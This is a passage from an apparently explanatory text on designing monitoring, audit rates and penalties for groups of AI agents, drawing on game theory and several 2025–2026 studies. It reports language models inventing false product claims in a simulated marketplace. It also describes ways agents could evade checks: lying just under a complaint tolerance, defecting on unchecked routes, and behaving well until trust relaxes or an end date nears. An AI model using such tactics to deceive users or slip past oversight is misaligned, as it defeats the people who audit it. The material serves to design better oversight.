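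The firms in the model agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it falls both when a firm produces more than agreed and when demand is weak. They therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, then for a fixed number of periods they all produce the larger amounts they would have chosen without an agreement, before returning to the restricted output.

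A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. At the agreed output, these two effects balance, so no firm gains by producing more. Every firm can work this out and therefore knows that a low price means weak demand rather than cheating. They must still fight the price war, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would do it.

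In one example, Green and Porter suppose that the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and that each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though none of them ever breaks the agreement. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight companies in the 1880s.

A designer who relies on base rates alone can be misled into ignoring flags. If deterrence has reduced defection to nearly zero, almost every flag will be a false alarm, but defection may be rare only because flags get a response. A designer should decide in advance how to respond and be wary of dropping the response after a run of false alarms.

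Unlike the firms, the designer of an AI system can investigate a suspected defection. Clearing an agent after reading its tool calls does not weaken deterrence, as long as the same investigation would have confirmed a real defection.

### Telling which agent defected

The firms in the cartel punish everybody because the price does not reveal who overproduced. In 1994, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed that patient agents can do much better when the signals distinguish one agent's deviation from another's, a condition called pairwise full rank.

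For two agents, A and B, that each either cooperate or defect, the condition concerns three lists of probabilities. The lists give the probability of every possible signal when both cooperate, when only A defects, and when only B defects. The condition holds if no list is a weighted combination of the other two. A single signal that either shows a flag or does not can never satisfy it, because each list then has only two numbers, and at least one of any three such lists is a weighted combination of the other two.

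A separate flag for each agent does satisfy it. With q = 0.25 and f = 0.05 for each flag, the probabilities are:

| | No flag | Only A flagged | Only B flagged | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 90.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| Only A defects | 71.25% | 23.75% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Only B defects | 71.25% | 3.75% | 23.75% | 1.25% |

Wolitzky shows why this helps. If the flags are separate, a flagged agent can compensate its partner instead of ending cooperation. With the payoffs above, suppose each flagged agent pays the other 10 points. Defecting gains an agent 2 points but raises its chance of being flagged by 0.2, which adds 2 points to its expected payment, so any payment above 10 deters defection. Each agent pays an average of half a point per round because of false alarms, but receives the same amount from the other's false alarms. The average payoff therefore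 stays at 3, whereas a shared flag would limit it to 2.5. Unless the designer collects the payments, the agents must care enough about later rounds to keep paying.

This doesn't work with a shared flag. If A paid B after every flag, A would have a reason to cooperate, but B would profit from causing flags.

A failed test of the whole program doesn't show which agent was responsible, so it is a poor basis for sanctions on individual agents. Records of which agent changed which file come closer to showing this. To enforce cooperation themselves, the agents also need to agree on what the records show. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (Berwanger and Ramanujam, 2017) points out that a grim trigger aimed at one agent works only if that agent's identity is common knowledge among the others. The paper proves that when agents cannot observe the overall state of the system, no algorithm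 can always determine whether a strategy for finding the deviator exists. If every agent can see the state, an algorithm can determine this even when the agents observe each other's actions imperfectly. Giving all the agents access to the same task board and file history therefore helps with enforcement as well as coordination.

Larger groups need more information in total to sustain cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) showed that cooperation depends on how heavily agents discount the future relative to how much information the monitoring can carry per agent. If they discount too heavily for the information available, they behave almost as if each round were the last. A single pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit per round, or 1/64 of a bit per agent in a group of 64.

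### Accumulating evidence over rounds

A flag in one round is weak evidence of defection, but an agent that often defects will collect more flags over many rounds than an honest one. A sequential test updates the evidence after every round and can stop at any time.

In a simple version, the monitor keeps a score for each agent, starting at 1. It multiplies the score by q/f after a round with a flag and by (1 − q)/(1 − f) after a round without one. With q = 0.25 and f = 0.05, these factors are 5 and about 0.79, so flags in each of the first three rounds would raise the score to 125.

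An honest agent's score has an expected value of 1 after every round. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, however long the test runs. This holds only if the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent in every round, so an honest agent whose unusual job always looks suspicious could have a higher chance of reaching 100.

The chance that an agent is a defector also depends on the base rate. If one agent in 50 defects in every round and the rest are honest, a score of 100 gives odds of 100 to 49, or a 67 per cent chance, that the agent is a defector. A score of 1,000 gives a 95 per cent chance.

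Waiting for more evidence gives a defector more time. An agent that defects every round reaches a score of 100 after 20 to 28 rounds on average. If it earns T = 5 per round instead of R = 3 until the monitor catches it after n rounds, and P = 1 from then on, it gains nothing overall by defecting when the discount factor δ satisfies δⁿ ≥ 1/2. This requires a δ of at least 0.5 when n is 1 and at least 0.966 when n is 20.

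*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) proves that sufficiently patient agents can sustain cooperation with tests of this kind. In its model, the agents agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities. For example, two coding agents might each agree to check a random half of the other's changes. Each agent can see whether the other checked a given change, but it has to infer from many changes whether the other is checking half. If a test rejects that hypothesis, both agents switch permanently to punishment.

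With N agents there are N tests, so Capitaine and colleagues divide the permitted chance of a false alarm by N. To keep the total chance at 1 per cent for ten agents, the threshold for each score would rise from 100 to 1,000. Detection would then take 31 to 38 rounds on average instead of 20 to 28.

The tests cannot catch very small deviations, but an agent gains little from them. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent shifts its probabilities by at most 0.02 in total, it gains at most 0.02 per round on average.

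Capitaine and colleagues compare two ways of testing. One runs continuously and limits the chance that an honest agent is ever punished, but their proof that it deters defection covers only agents that deviate in the same way throughout. An agent might instead behave well at first and defect later. In the scoring example, 100 honest rounds would typically push the agent's score so low that it could then defect for about four times as long before the score reached 100.

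The other method divides the rounds into batches and tests each batch separately, so an agent cannot carry over credit from earlier batches. It deters any pattern of deviation, but each test can raise a false alarm. If the chance is 1 per cent per batch, an honest agent has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 100 batches.

A common compromise, CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), keeps a running score that cannot fall below its starting value. An agent therefore cannot build up much credit for good behavior, but an honest agent will still set off a false alarm eventually.

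### Switching rules for learning agents

These tests assume that someone has specified what cooperation looks like. Agents that learn by trial and error have to work this out. One approach is to train each agent in a cooperative policy and a punishing one, and give it a rule for switching between them. Researchers have proposed rules that use different kinds of evidence:

- **The partner's actions.** The agent switches when its partner does something that the cooperative policy would not do. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich developed this approach in 2017. It can react immediately, but the agent must be able to see what its partner does. It also risks false alarms when there are several good ways to do a task, as there usually are in writing or coding.
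- **The agent's own reward.** The agent switches when its average reward falls below what mutual cooperation should bring, minus a margin. Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed this in another paper that year. The agent does not need to see its partner, but it can mistake bad luck for defection. In a larger group, it also cannot tell whom to blame.
- **A trained detector.** The agent switches when a separate model estimates that its partner is probably not cooperating. Weixun Wang and others used such a detector in 2018. It can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, but it may fail on kinds of defection that were missing from its training.

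For the reward rule, the margin should depend on how many rounds the agent has observed. Suppose cooperation brings an average reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent switches if its average falls below 2. An honest partner would trigger the switch about 16 per cent of the time after four rounds, but only about 2 per cent of the time after 16.

A detector's estimate also depends on the base rate in its training data. If half the training examples were defections but only 2 per cent of real actions are, an action that the detector rates as 90 per cent likely to be a defection has only about a 16 per cent chance of being one (odds of 9 to 49 instead of 9 to 1).

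### A marketplace that sees only complaints

Sometimes nobody can check an agent's actions. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace where language models wrote product listings for competing merchants. A model could attract buyers by inventing features, such as calling a product waterproof when it wasn't. The platform could not check the claims and saw only customers' complaints.

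Telling the models to be honest did not work well. When their prompts also told them that their only objective was to beat competitors, 43 to 93 per cent of the claims they added were false across six wordings of the honesty instruction. The prompts partly caused this. Another version of the prompts, which produced similar rates, told the models to "ignore generic disclaimers", and they could have taken the request for honesty to be one of these.

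Complaints are a noisy signal of the usual kind. Some misled customers complain, which corresponds to detection, and so do some satisfied ones, which corresponds to false alarms. The signal is also biased, because Yang and colleagues assume that customers are less likely to question the claims of a highly rated seller. Their penalty, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation each round by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

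where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. A seller with a lower reputation makes fewer sales, and its reputation recovers gradually.

The tolerance τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, 5 per cent of satisfied customers complained and τ was 7.5 per cent. A platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, if enough sellers are honest. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, to compensate for complaints their customers do not make. The platform cannot estimate λ from complaints, so the researchers derived it from an assumed relationship between reputation and complaints.

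CARP was the only penalty in the comparison that did not reduce honest sellers' sales.

| Penalty | Sales that honest sellers kept |
|---|---|
| In proportion to all complaints | 91% |
| Recent complaints count more | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole record | 96% |
| CUSUM | 96% |
| CARP without the tolerance | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

It also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models tested: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Part of the benefit came from dishonest sellers losing customers, which helps buyers even if those sellers keep lying.

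The penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. They became more honest only when the researchers added a note to the prompt after each fall in reputation, telling the model that whatever it had changed in its last listing was hurting its sales and that it should reverse the change. When the note stayed in the prompt for later rounds, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others. A neutral note of the same length, added at the same times, had almost no effect.

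Yang and colleagues interpret the change as self-interest rather than obedience, because the note never mentions honesty and appears only after a loss. But the note is still an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have drawn the lesson themselves. A platform may also be unable to add such a note to another company's agent.

A seller can exploit this tolerance by keeping its lies just below the limit. Models told to try this misjudged the limit, made 47 to 77 per cent of their added claims false, and lost their reputations. More capable models might judge it better. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller that judged the limit perfectly would mislead only 2.3 per cent of buyers, but this figure appears to leave out their own assumption about trusted sellers. Their value of λ, about 3.6, implies that customers misled by a top-rated seller are 4.6 times less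 likely to complain. At most 22 per cent of them would complain, so the seller could make about 15 per cent of its added claims false without penalty.

Small sellers would need extra protection. If an honest seller has 100 customers in a round and each has a 5 per cent chance of complaining by mistake, the complaint rate will exceed 7.5 per cent in about 13 per cent of rounds. With 1,000 customers, this would almost never happen. A platform could wait until a seller has enough customers before applying the penalty, or add up complaints over several rounds. It might also need a separate tolerance for each type of product, since honest clothes sellers may get more complaints than honest booksellers.

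Yang and colleagues did not test colluding merchants or a live marketplace. Their model also leaves out false complaints by competitors, which could push an honest seller above the tolerance.

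## Deciding how often to check

A monitor that reads every log and reruns every test may use as much computing power as the agents it watches, so most designers will check only a sample of actions. The agents may then adjust their behaviour to the size of the sample, and the monitor may change the sample in response, a situation game theorists call an inspection game.

### The inspection game

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model two language models this way. A solver answers a question and can either comply or defect, for example by giving a persuasive answer that is wrong. An auditor then decides whether to send the answer for a thorough review. Their payoffs depend on six quantities:

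- r_A is the solver's reward for complying, and also for any answer that the auditor leaves alone.
- r_M is its reward if a review finds a defection. The penalty gap is r_A − r_M.
- Ω is what the solver gains from defecting, whether or not a review follows.
- r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a defection.
- r_audit is the cost of any review.
- r_fp is an extra charge for reviewing an answer that was fine.

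Suppose Ω = 2, the penalty gap is 10, r_catch = 5, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 0. With r_A set to 0 for convenience, the payoffs are as follows, the solver's first:

| | Auditor reviews | Auditor does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Solver complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Solver defects | −8, 4 | 2, 0 |

If the solver complies, the auditor gains 1 by not reviewing. If the auditor doesn't review, the solver gains 2 by defecting. If the solver defects, the auditor gains 4 by reviewing, and a solver that expects a review does better by complying. For any pair of definite choices, one of them would do better by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

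It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random and neither can gain by changing its probabilities. Let a be the probability of a review. The solver earns r_A by complying and r_A + Ω − a(r_A − r_M) by defecting. These are equal when

a = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

Let h be the probability that the solver complies. The auditor earns nothing by leaving an answer alone and (1 − h)r_catch − h·r_fp − r_audit by reviewing it. These are equal when

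h = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

With the numbers above, the auditor reviews 2/10 = 20 per cent of answers and the solver complies 4/5 = 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 answers, 20 are defections and the auditor misses 16 of them.

### The paradox of penalties

Doubling the penalty gap to 20 halves the review rate to 10 per cent and leaves compliance at 80 per cent. The solver would comply more if the auditor kept reviewing at the old rate, but an auditor that finds fewer defections has less reason to review. Undetected defections rise from 16 to 18 per 100 answers.

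The formula for compliance contains only the auditor's payoffs, so those are what a designer has to change.

| Change | Review rate | Compliance | Undetected defections per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 16 |
| Penalty gap doubled to 20 | 10% | 80% | 18 |
| Reward for a catch doubled to 10 | 20% | 90% | 8 |
| Cost of a review halved to 0.5 | 20% | 90% | 8 |
| Charge of 1 for reviewing a good answer | 20% | 67% | 27 |

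George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). Gary Becker (1968) had assumed that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against a fixed chance of punishment, so in his analysis harsher penalties deterred crime. Tsebelis let the police respond as well, and concluded that under a wide range of conditions a harsher penalty reduces enforcement and leaves the amount of crime unchanged. He argued that a government wanting less crime should instead change the payoffs of the police. But Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, used another version of the game to argue that this can have the opposite effect.

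The paradox holds only if the penalty doesn't affect the auditor's payoffs. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke the payoffs into their parts, set their values from empirical studies, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. If the auditor in the example received half of the penalty gap for each catch, doubling the gap would also double r_catch, which would raise compliance to 90 per cent.

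Another objection is that real agents do not calculate an equilibrium. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) study a model in which citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, this produces a cycle in which crime falls, inspectors stop inspecting, crime returns, and inspection picks up again. A designer who saw only the low-crime part of the cycle could easily conclude that checking was no longer necessary.

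In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycle by wiping out one of the strategies. Crime is then more likely to disappear if penalties are either high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and intermediate penalties are the least effective. Penalties matter again here, but only because nobody in the model reinvents a strategy that has died out. A language model that samples its actions, or an operator that installs a new model, can bring defection back at any time.

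Ishikawa and Fontanari also found that when inspectors are very scarce, the outcome depends on the starting level of crime and not on the penalties. If crime starts out rare, everyone ends up a criminal. This is probably because the few inspectors find too little crime to make inspecting worthwhile, so they all stop, and no inspectors are left for others to imitate when crime spreads. A monitor should therefore keep checking at some minimum rate even when it has found nothing for a long time.

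### Committing to a rate

The simplest solution is for the designer to fix the review rate so that the auditor cannot lower it. At a rate of 21 per cent, the solver always complies, because defecting gains it 2 and the expected penalty is 2.1. Reviews then cost 0.21 per answer, only 0.01 more than in the mixed equilibrium, and the designer eliminates the 20 defections per 100 answers that occur in that equilibrium.

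The auditor would not choose to review at a fixed rate of 21 per cent, because it would lose 0.21 per answer and never catch anyone, whereas it breaks even in the mixed equilibrium. Something other than its own rewards has to keep it reviewing, such as a program that draws the sample and holds each sampled answer until the review is complete.

Harsher penalties are effective again once the checking rate is fixed. If the penalty gap doubles, a rate just above 10 per cent is still enough for full compliance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general version of this for an authority that commits to audit rates for different claims. Raising the penalty can't hurt the authority, because the authority can then lower each audit rate in proportion, which leaves the agents' incentives unchanged and reduces spending on audits.

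Behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold. In one of their examples, half the agents are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and an agent loses 4 if an audit exposes a false claim. An agent entitled to 1 that claims 2 expects 2 − 4p, where p is the audit rate, so it lies when p is below 25 per cent and tells the truth above that. The authority's payoff is 1.875 just above the threshold. At exactly 25 per cent, these agents are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and if they all lie, the authority's payoff is 0.25.

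A designer who can only estimate the agents' gain should therefore review more often than the estimate requires. If Ω in the solver's game is 2.2 rather than 2, a review rate of 21 per cent does not deter cheating. A rate of 25 per cent costs 0.04 more per answer and works for any Ω below 2.5.

The agents also have to know the checking rate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) point out in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that an agent responds to the rate it expects, so if it underestimates a hidden rate, some of the checking is wasted. They allow that secrecy might help in ways their model leaves out, for instance if agents dislike not knowing the odds. A designer can publish the rate and still keep secret which actions the monitor will check.

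There is some evidence that language-model agents respond to penalties under a set audit scheme. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a stricter penalty reduced the share of audits that found a violation to 17 per cent. Bad approvals stayed at or below 1.2 per cent whatever the audit budget, so checking more claims did little to reduce them.

Larger audits in that experiment found violations more often, but mostly because they checked more claims. If each claim has a 3 per cent chance of containing an inconsistency, an audit of two claims finds at least one about 6 per cent of the time, and an audit of eight about 22 per cent. A designer who increases checking and then sees more failed audits shouldn't conclude that the agents are behaving worse.

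### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues used a controller instead of commitment. Because models in training change their behaviour gradually, the controller can keep adjusting both models' rewards to hold the solver near full compliance without constant auditing.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then either wrote one test intended to expose a bug or let the program pass. Standard tests showed whether the program was correct. They trained the two in turn, and after each round the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, increasingly picking those that had worked well. It scored the sets using values that the designer would plausibly hold: 1 for a correct program that the auditor passed, 0.5 for a bug the auditor caught, 0.1 for an abstention,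 −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug.

The paper counts every incorrect program that the solver submitted as a hallucination.

| Training | Hallucinations as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed reward for right or wrong | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

The 52 per cent reduction reported in the paper's abstract comes from comparing the last two rows. Adding an auditor made almost no difference while the rewards stayed fixed.

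Part of the improvement came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, the hallucination rate was 57 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the pair trained with the fixed right-or-wrong reward. But the solver abstained much more, solved fewer problems, and scored worse on the designer's values than it had before training. When it did answer, it was right more often than the other versions, so it had learned something about when to abstain.

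Agarwal and colleagues' experiment was small. They trained each version with only one random seed, on tasks where running the code shows who was right. A wrong program from a 7-billion-parameter model is also more likely to be an honest failure than a defection. The results are weak evidence about larger models, which may be better at recognising that they don't know an answer but also better at writing bugs that an auditor misses. The experiment also didn't test whether reviews and compliance settle at the rates in the formulas.

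### Checking less as trust grows

When the same agents work together for a long time, each can base its checking on the other's record. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring and model it with a simple rule:

1. Check the partner every round and copy its last action, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.
2. Once the partner's cooperative actions outnumber its defections by a set threshold, cooperate, and check only with probability p.
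3. If one of these checks finds a defection, go back to tit-for-tat for good.

The simulations used populations of 100 agents that tended to copy strategies that earned more. The trust rule competed with ordinary tit-for-tat, with agents that always cooperated or always defected, and with an exploiter that cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects. In the main comparison, the threshold was 3, p was 0.25, games averaged 50 rounds, and a check cost a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation. Over 50 rounds with a reliable partner, tit-for-tat spends 12.5 units on checking and the trust rule spends about 3.7.

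The benefit depended on the game.

| Game | How common the trust rule became | Effect of adding trust and exploitation on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The most common strategy at intermediate checking costs | Higher at every checking cost tested |
| Snowdrift | Common, alongside unconditional cooperation | Small |
| Stag hunt | Common, alongside unconditional cooperation | Almost none, unless agents made errors |

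In a stag hunt, reciprocating agents help start cooperation. After that, agents that always cooperate do just as well without the effort of checking, so a designer can concentrate checks at the beginning. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that always cooperate barely survive, so some checking has to continue indefinitely.

Errors made the trust rule more useful. When two tit-for-tat agents play each other, one accidental defection provokes retaliation, which provokes more retaliation. An agent that isn't checking misses most accidental defections, so it doesn't retaliate against them. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust raised cooperation most when agents took the wrong action 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and it still helped at error rates as high as 10 per cent. In the stag hunt, trust helped only when agents made errors.

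Lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where an exploiter has the most to gain. At p = 0.25, an exploiter defects about four times on average before a check catches it. At p = 0.04, it defects about 21 times in the 47 rounds that remain after the threshold.

Whether exploiting a partner's trust pays depends on how many rounds remain. At the largest temptation in the model, a defector earns 2 per round from a cooperator, instead of the 1 it would get by cooperating, and nothing once its partner stops trusting it. With 47 rounds left and a probability p = 0.25 of being checked each round, an exploiter expects about 8 points, while a cooperator earns 47. Occasional checks are therefore enough to deter exploitation when the relationship has this long left.

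In the simulation, no agent knows which round will be the last. With the same payoffs, an agent that did know would do best to start defecting three rounds before the end if p = 0.25, and 17 rounds before if p = 0.04. A monitor should therefore check more often as a known finishing date approaches, or before giving a trusted agent an unusually valuable task.

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once oversight relaxes. A longer trial period would only delay such an agent, but it does help against agents that defect occasionally. An agent that defects in a tenth of rounds has a 73 per cent chance of passing three checks in a row, but less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 29.

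The model does not include language models, and Perret and colleagues fixed the threshold and p instead of letting them evolve. They also assumed that an agent never regains lost trust. With error-prone agents, this assumption greatly increases monitoring, because a single detected accident brings back checking in every round.

### Where to aim a limited budget

Checking a sample is less effective when the checks can miss faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 per cent (0.4 × 0.8) in one audit and 69 per cent over three annual audits if the fault remains.

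The book recommends better detection and better targeting over more auditors. In its formula, though, inspecting a quarter more controls raises the chance of finding a fault from 32 to 40 per cent, and so does making each inspection a quarter more accurate, so the choice between them depends on which takes fewer resources. Targeting can double the chance to 64 per cent if the auditor knows which half of the controls contains the fault and inspects only within that half. But an agent that learns which half the auditor ignores will defect there instead.

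Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse this kind of displacement. In one of their examples, a loan applicant can reach the lender's required score by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, faking its income, which costs 0.3, or faking its assets, which costs 0.2. If the lender detects a fake, the applicant ends up 2 units worse off than if it had been accepted. Checking each claim 5 per cent of the time adds an average of 0.1 to the cost of faking, so the applicant still fakes its assets. Checking 40 per cent of the time raises the average cost of faking to at least 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

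The lender could check much less often. Faking assets becomes unprofitable once the lender checks 20 per cent of asset claims, because 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, and faking income becomes unprofitable at 15 per cent. But if the lender checks only asset claims, the applicant will fake its income instead. Each profitable way of cheating therefore needs its own minimum rate of checking. Checking more than that costs money and risks false accusations without deterring any more cheating.

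When the budget won't cover every route, the next check should go where it deters the most harm for the resources it uses, which may not be where the largest single fraud is possible. Suppose another hour spent checking agents' test reports would deter four agents whose false reports each do 10 units of harm, while an hour spent on expense claims would deter one agent that pads its claims by 25. The hour should go to the test reports, where it prevents 40 units of harm. As the easily deterred agents stop cheating, further checks on test reports prevent less harm, and the designer should move to expenses once checks there prevent more. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that dividing the budget this way is optimal when each agent has a single route and easily deterred agents are at least as common and as harmful as the rest. Some defection will usually remain, because deterring the last few agents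 would take more resources than the prevented harm is worth.

This step-by-step method can fail when agents have several routes. Suppose there are four routes, each agent can use two of them, and checking half the actions on a route is enough to close it. Spreading a budget that could close two routes evenly across all four would deter nobody, because only a quarter of the actions on each route would be checked. Spending it all on two routes would deter every agent that can use only those two. With many routes and a hard limit on the budget, finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If the designer can instead buy extra checks at a fixed price, a fast exact method exists.

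An audit budget also has to cover the case where many agents defect at once. In Das and colleagues' example, with payments of 1 and 2, an audit rate just above 25 per cent keeps agents honest. If 100 agents are all honest, 50 claim the larger payment, so 13 audits are enough. If all 100 claim it, 13 audits cover only 13 per cent of claims, and agents gain by lying. Both situations are equilibria, and the authority needs more than 25 audits to rule out the one in which agents lie.

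Das and colleagues find that when most agents are entitled to the largest payment, the authority may do better to let the rest claim it falsely than to pay for enough audits to stop them. Their model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, and they leave noisy audits to later work.

A designer who doesn't know what agents stand to gain can learn it by trying different checking rates. In the model of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, how fast the designer learns depends on how the gains are distributed. If the gains vary smoothly and each agent has one route, running the system for a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average loss per round to about a tenth. If the gains cluster at a few values, the loss falls only to about a fifth, because the designer has to locate each cluster separately. Copies of one model probably have clustered gains, so calculating the gain directly from the scoring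 rules is more useful for them.

### Setting a rate

The following procedure assumes that the designer can fix the rate and that every flag leads to the same penalty.

1. Estimate the most that an agent can gain from one defection, and how much it loses if the monitor flags it. In the solver's case these were 2 and 10.
2. Measure the monitor's detection rate q and false-alarm rate f on planted cases. Honest agents sometimes pay the penalty too, so the minimum rate is the gain divided by (q − f) times the penalty. With q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, it is 2/(0.85 × 10), or about 24 per cent. If the answer is above 100 per cent, checking can't deter the agent without a larger penalty or a smaller gain.
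3. Add a margin for error in these estimates. A rate of 30 per cent would deter any gain below 2.55.
4. Repeat the calculation for every route by which the agent could profit, and add up the cost. If the total exceeds the budget, close some routes completely before spending anything on the others, or look for cheaper checks.
5. Tell the agents the rate, and have software outside the monitor's control choose the actions at random.
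6. Check a new agent every time at first, then lower the rate in stages, but not below the minimum. Start again after any change to the agent's model or prompt, and raise the rate before large tasks and near the end of a project.
7. Keep checking when the checks find nothing, and plant an occasional defection to confirm that the monitor still catches it.

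## Responding to defection and paying for enforcement

Checking deters defection only if an agent loses something when the monitor flags it. If defecting gains the agent 2, the detection rate is q = 0.9 and the false-positive rate is f = 0.05, even checking every action fails to deter defection if the penalty is below about 2.35.

The penalty also has to affect whoever or whatever determines the agent's behaviour. A language model has no use for money, so a fine works only if the agent's instructions or training give it a reason to protect its balance, or if its principal pays the fine and then changes the agent. In the marketplace simulation, lost reputation alone barely reduced lying.

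### What each response needs

| Response | Information it needs |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing cooperation | What one's own partner did, and a way to recognise it next time |
| Graduated sanctions | A lasting record of each agent's earlier offences |
| Fines | Which agent defected, and how much it could gain |
| Exclusion | Strong evidence, and an identity that the agent cannot shed |
| Reputation | How an agent treated others, and preferably why |
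| Binding contracts | Verified actions of everyone who signed |
| Delegation to a mediator | Which agents delegated, and control over their actions |

**Withdrawing cooperation** is how grim trigger and tit-for-tat respond to defection. Between two agents this hurts only the defector, but in a larger group it also hurts the other cooperators. Suppose a contributor in the seven-agent public goods game responds to a free-rider by keeping its own 20 tokens. The free-rider and the five other contributors each lose about 4.6 tokens. The agent that withdrew gains 15.4 tokens, so the others cannot easily tell whether it is retaliating or free-riding.

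**Graduated sanctions** start small and grow with repeated or serious offences. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described them in many long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. They suit a monitor that makes mistakes. If the chance f of flagging an honest agent in a given round is 0.05 and one flag leads to removal, an honest agent has a 64 per cent chance of being removed within 20 rounds. If removal takes three flags, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. An agent that defects every round is still removed after 3.3 rounds on average when the chance q of flagging a defection is 0.9.

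The drawback is that an agent can defect without penalty until its first warning. An operator that frequently starts new agents would get this grace period for each one, so the record should be kept per principal rather than per agent. Software can apply the steps automatically. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) adapts a design by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which one program monitors market signals and another escalates the penalties.

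**Fines** are easier to match to the gain from defecting. The designer also has to decide who receives them. Paying them to the monitor gives it a reason to look harder, but also a reason to accuse honest agents. Destroying the money removes the incentive to make false accusations, but every false alarm then wastes resources.

**Exclusion** removes an agent from the group. It has little effect on an agent that can return under another name, and members may use it too readily. Suppose six agents each contribute all 20 of their tokens and a seventh contributes 10. If the six expel the seventh, each gains about 2.3 tokens because they no longer share the pot with it. The expelled agent loses about 19.7, so the seven together are 6 tokens worse off.

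**Reputation** lets agents withdraw cooperation from a defector they have never dealt with before. But the defector may have been punishing a cheater, and a list of its actions alone does not distinguish punishment from cheating.

**Binding contracts** change the payoffs. Suppose two agents face a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and each agrees to pay the other 2 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. An agent that defects on a cooperator now gets 3 − 2 = 1. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2, instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. Each agent therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

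The contract still depends on monitoring, because someone has to establish who cooperated before any payment is due. With an imperfect monitor, cooperating raises an agent's expected receipts by only (q − f) times the payment. Defecting gains an agent 1 in this game, so the payment must exceed 1/(q − f), which is 5 when q = 0.25 and f = 0.05. If the monitor cannot distinguish cooperation from defection at all, q equals f and no payment is large enough.

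**Delegation to a mediator** means handing one's decision to a program whose plan is public. In the same prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. The mediator does not need to detect defection because it carries out the actions itself. Delegation is practical for placing bids or spending a budget. It is less useful for tasks that require effort, such as careful code review, because the mediator would have to do the review itself.

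### Comparing four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts using the same models and games. It proved that all four can sustain cooperation between self-interested agents, provided, for repetition and reputation, that the agents are likely enough to play again. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, so none of them guarantees cooperation.

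They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. The prompts told each of the six to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
- a public goods game with three players and α = 1.5;
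- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5 and the one that undercuts the other earns more;
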